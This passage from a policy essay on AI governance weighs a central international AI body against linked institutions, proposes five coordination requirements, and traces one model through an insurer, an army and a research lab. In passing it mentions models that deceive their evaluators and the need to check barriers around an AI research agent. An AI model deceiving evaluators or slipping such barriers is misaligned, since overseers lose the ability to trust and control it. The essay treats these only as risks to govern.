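A central body could also save money and talent. Separate organisations each have to hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and small countries can't afford to send delegates to every meeting. The savings would be greatest on technical questions that all the organisations share, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators. Judging whether a military strike is lawful or a dismissal is fair would still require other expertise.

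Smaller groups reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries wasn't the only reason for the delay. A negotiation on work, weapons and advanced AI would have both problems, too many parties and too many subjects.

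The risk of capture is harder to judge. With a single regulator, a company that wants weak rules has only one office to lobby. But dividing regulation among many bodies can favor powerful companies and countries, which can send people to a dozen meetings while a union or a poor country can't. A central body that fails may also do more damage, because it can block better efforts or discredit the idea of central regulation.

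Governments often take a proposal to whichever organisation is most likely to give them what they want, a practice called forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body might deter forum shopping, but that the practice can sometimes be beneficial. After Russia and the United States weakened the mandate in Geneva, supporters of a weapons treaty could still turn to the UN General Assembly. If a single body that worked by consensus had handled all AI issues, they would have had no other forum.

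Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than none. They recommend watching whether existing institutions organise themselves. Some later work also favours linking existing institutions over creating a new central one. In 2024 Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that strengthening existing institutions was more realistic, and the UN's advisory body on AI decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being.

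Since then, institutions have continued to handle civilian and military AI separately. Governments repeated this separation when they created the UN panel in 2025. This is a reason to make coordination a duty, because organisations often ignore each other when coordination is optional.

### Whether a joint bill unites its opponents

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome opponents' delays. Suppose separate measures on jobs, weapons and advanced AI each have 65 supporters, and a senator who dislikes one part of a joint bill votes against all of it. If the same 35 senators oppose every part, the joint bill still gets 65 votes. If opinions on the three parts are unrelated, it gets only about 27 votes (0.65³ = 0.27) and fails.

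A joint bill can also gain votes through deals, since a senator who badly wants help for dismissed workers may accept rules on weapons in return. But joining subjects usually helps the opposition when each subject has determined opponents of its own, as seems likely here.

Events in September 2026 suggest another way to build a coalition. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that a draft by Senate negotiators combined the power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Two days later, a broad group of organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to Senate leaders to oppose trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

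Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute all signed the letter. These groups have quite different concerns, but they asked for the same few measures, chiefly binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not include these in their minimum demands.

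The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the rules themselves in separate laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day in October, one Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, and another proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. Governments can coordinate such laws through common procedures, which give opponents less to unite against.

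### Five minimum requirements

Five procedures would deal with the main gaps between the domains:

1. a scientific body that may study military AI;
2. a common system for reporting incidents;
3. a check for spillovers before a government adopts a measure;
4. a published rule for trade-offs;
5. a named body that has to act on the results.

The scientific body is the easiest to create. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the UN panel's scope and could vote to include it. If that might drive Russia or the United States away, the Assembly could instead set up a second panel on military AI. The two panels could share some members and write a joint chapter each year.

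The OECD's public monitor is a weak start on incident reporting. It lists the OpenAI breach and has an entry on weapons, OECD's *UN and Red Cross Urge Global Regulation of Autonomous AI Weapons* (2026), but that entry covers an appeal for regulation, not something a weapon did. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Because the monitor relies on published articles, it also misses whatever armies and companies don't disclose.

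Aviation has a way to share lessons from mistakes while protecting secrecy. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the lessons. Military analysts could report to a similar office whose staff had security clearances. In the workplace, the office should collect reports of wrong decisions about people, such as a dismissal based on false data. Job cuts aren't malfunctions, so they belong in employment statistics.

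The check for spillovers needs strict limits. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, and between 2010 and 2018 the full studies took four and a half years on average. A new AI model would be obsolete by then. Most measures should get only a two-page screening within 30 days, in which other ministries say whether they expect a serious effect on their own work. Only measures that could plausibly have such an effect should get a full study, because when spillovers are small, the effort of coordinating can easily outweigh the benefit.

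A rule for trade-offs might read as follows:

- No option may leave a lethal or otherwise irreversible decision to a machine.
- Ministers compare the remaining options by their expected harms, and publish how uncertain the estimates are.
- If the estimates are too uncertain to separate two options, ministers choose the one that is easier to reverse.
- They state who will lose from the decision and what those people will get in return.

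An economist might accept this rule because it limits serious mistakes, and a Catholic because it respects human dignity. It is concrete enough to avoid the vagueness that Stix and Maas feared. But the rule should state who may grant an exception, for example to defend a city against bombers, because otherwise officials will invent exceptions during a crisis.

Reports achieve little if no one has to respond to them. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes to aircraft, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. A small coordinating office under the president or prime minister could work similarly. It would require answers from ministries and, if two of them still disagreed, bring the dispute to the cabinet on a fixed date. This wouldn't require a single AI authority, because the ministries would keep their experts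 and powers.

### Applying the requirements to one model

A company in an EU country that has adopted all five requirements might build a general-purpose model that an insurer, the army and the company's own research laboratory want to use. Today the AI Act would require the company to assess catastrophic risks. Under the new system, the coordinating office would also ask the labour and defence ministries which faults worried them most, and the company would test for those before anyone used the model.

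The insurer wants to use the model to rank job applicants and to replace 400 claims clerks. For the ranking, its managers would follow the Act's coming rules on trained overseers and also report serious errors to the common incident office. For the clerks, they would consult staff under redundancy law, as they do today, and send the number of jobs lost to the statistics office.

The clerks would gain little, because none of the five requirements gives them a right to their jobs. The requirements would mainly change what the government does next. If the labour ministry proposed monthly payments for people who had lost their jobs, other ministries would have to consider whether the payments might make citizens more dependent on the state. The labour ministry might then decide to give people shares in AI companies as well.

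The army wants to begin sorting possible targets with the model within a month. Today the army would mostly check its own compliance with the law of war. Under the new system, the defence ministry would first send its plan to the coordinating office. The AI regulator might object that such a short deadline would lead the developer to cut tests on a model the insurer also uses. The ministry might then start by using the model for translation and supplies, and wait for the tests before using it to sort targets.

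Officers and their critics could also agree in advance on what counts as human control. For example, analysts might have to catch 190 of 200 planted errors in an exercise at wartime speed. If they caught only 120, the army couldn't use the model to recommend targets, even if a person had approved every recommendation. Amnesty might still object to the whole system, but both sides would be arguing about a result they could check.

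In the laboratory, an AI agent helps build the next model. Today the company's own safety framework largely governs this work. The rule for trade-offs would require a named research director to approve any irreversible step, such as releasing the new model's files. The AI regulator could send evaluators to test the new model before the company relied on it internally, as the SAFE AI draft would allow in the United States. People still wouldn't understand everything the agent did, so the evaluators would have to check the barriers around the agent before it started work.

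Six weeks later, army analysts notice in an exercise that the model often treats old records as current. The Act doesn't require them to tell anyone outside the army. Under the new system, they would report the fault within three days. Staff at the incident office would remove the military details, reproduce the fault with harmless records and warn the other users. The insurer might find that it had been wrongly refusing 200 claims a month because the model treated customers' old addresses as current. If the warning came three months before the insurer would have noticed the fault itself, it would spare 600 customers. The laboratory could check whether its agent had relied on outdated test results.

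Now suppose the developer needs two weeks to correct the fault. The insurer can manage without the model, but the army is at war and wants to keep using it. The coordinating office would apply the published rule, which would require the army to stop using the model for targets, because a wrong strike is irreversible, but allow it to keep using the model for supplies. If the defence minister wanted an exception, the cabinet would have to decide within 48 hours and explain its decision to a parliamentary committee in private.

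If the developer were in California, the country could still control what its own insurer and army did with the model. But it couldn't send evaluators into the laboratory, so overseeing the AI research would depend on American law or an agreement with the United States.
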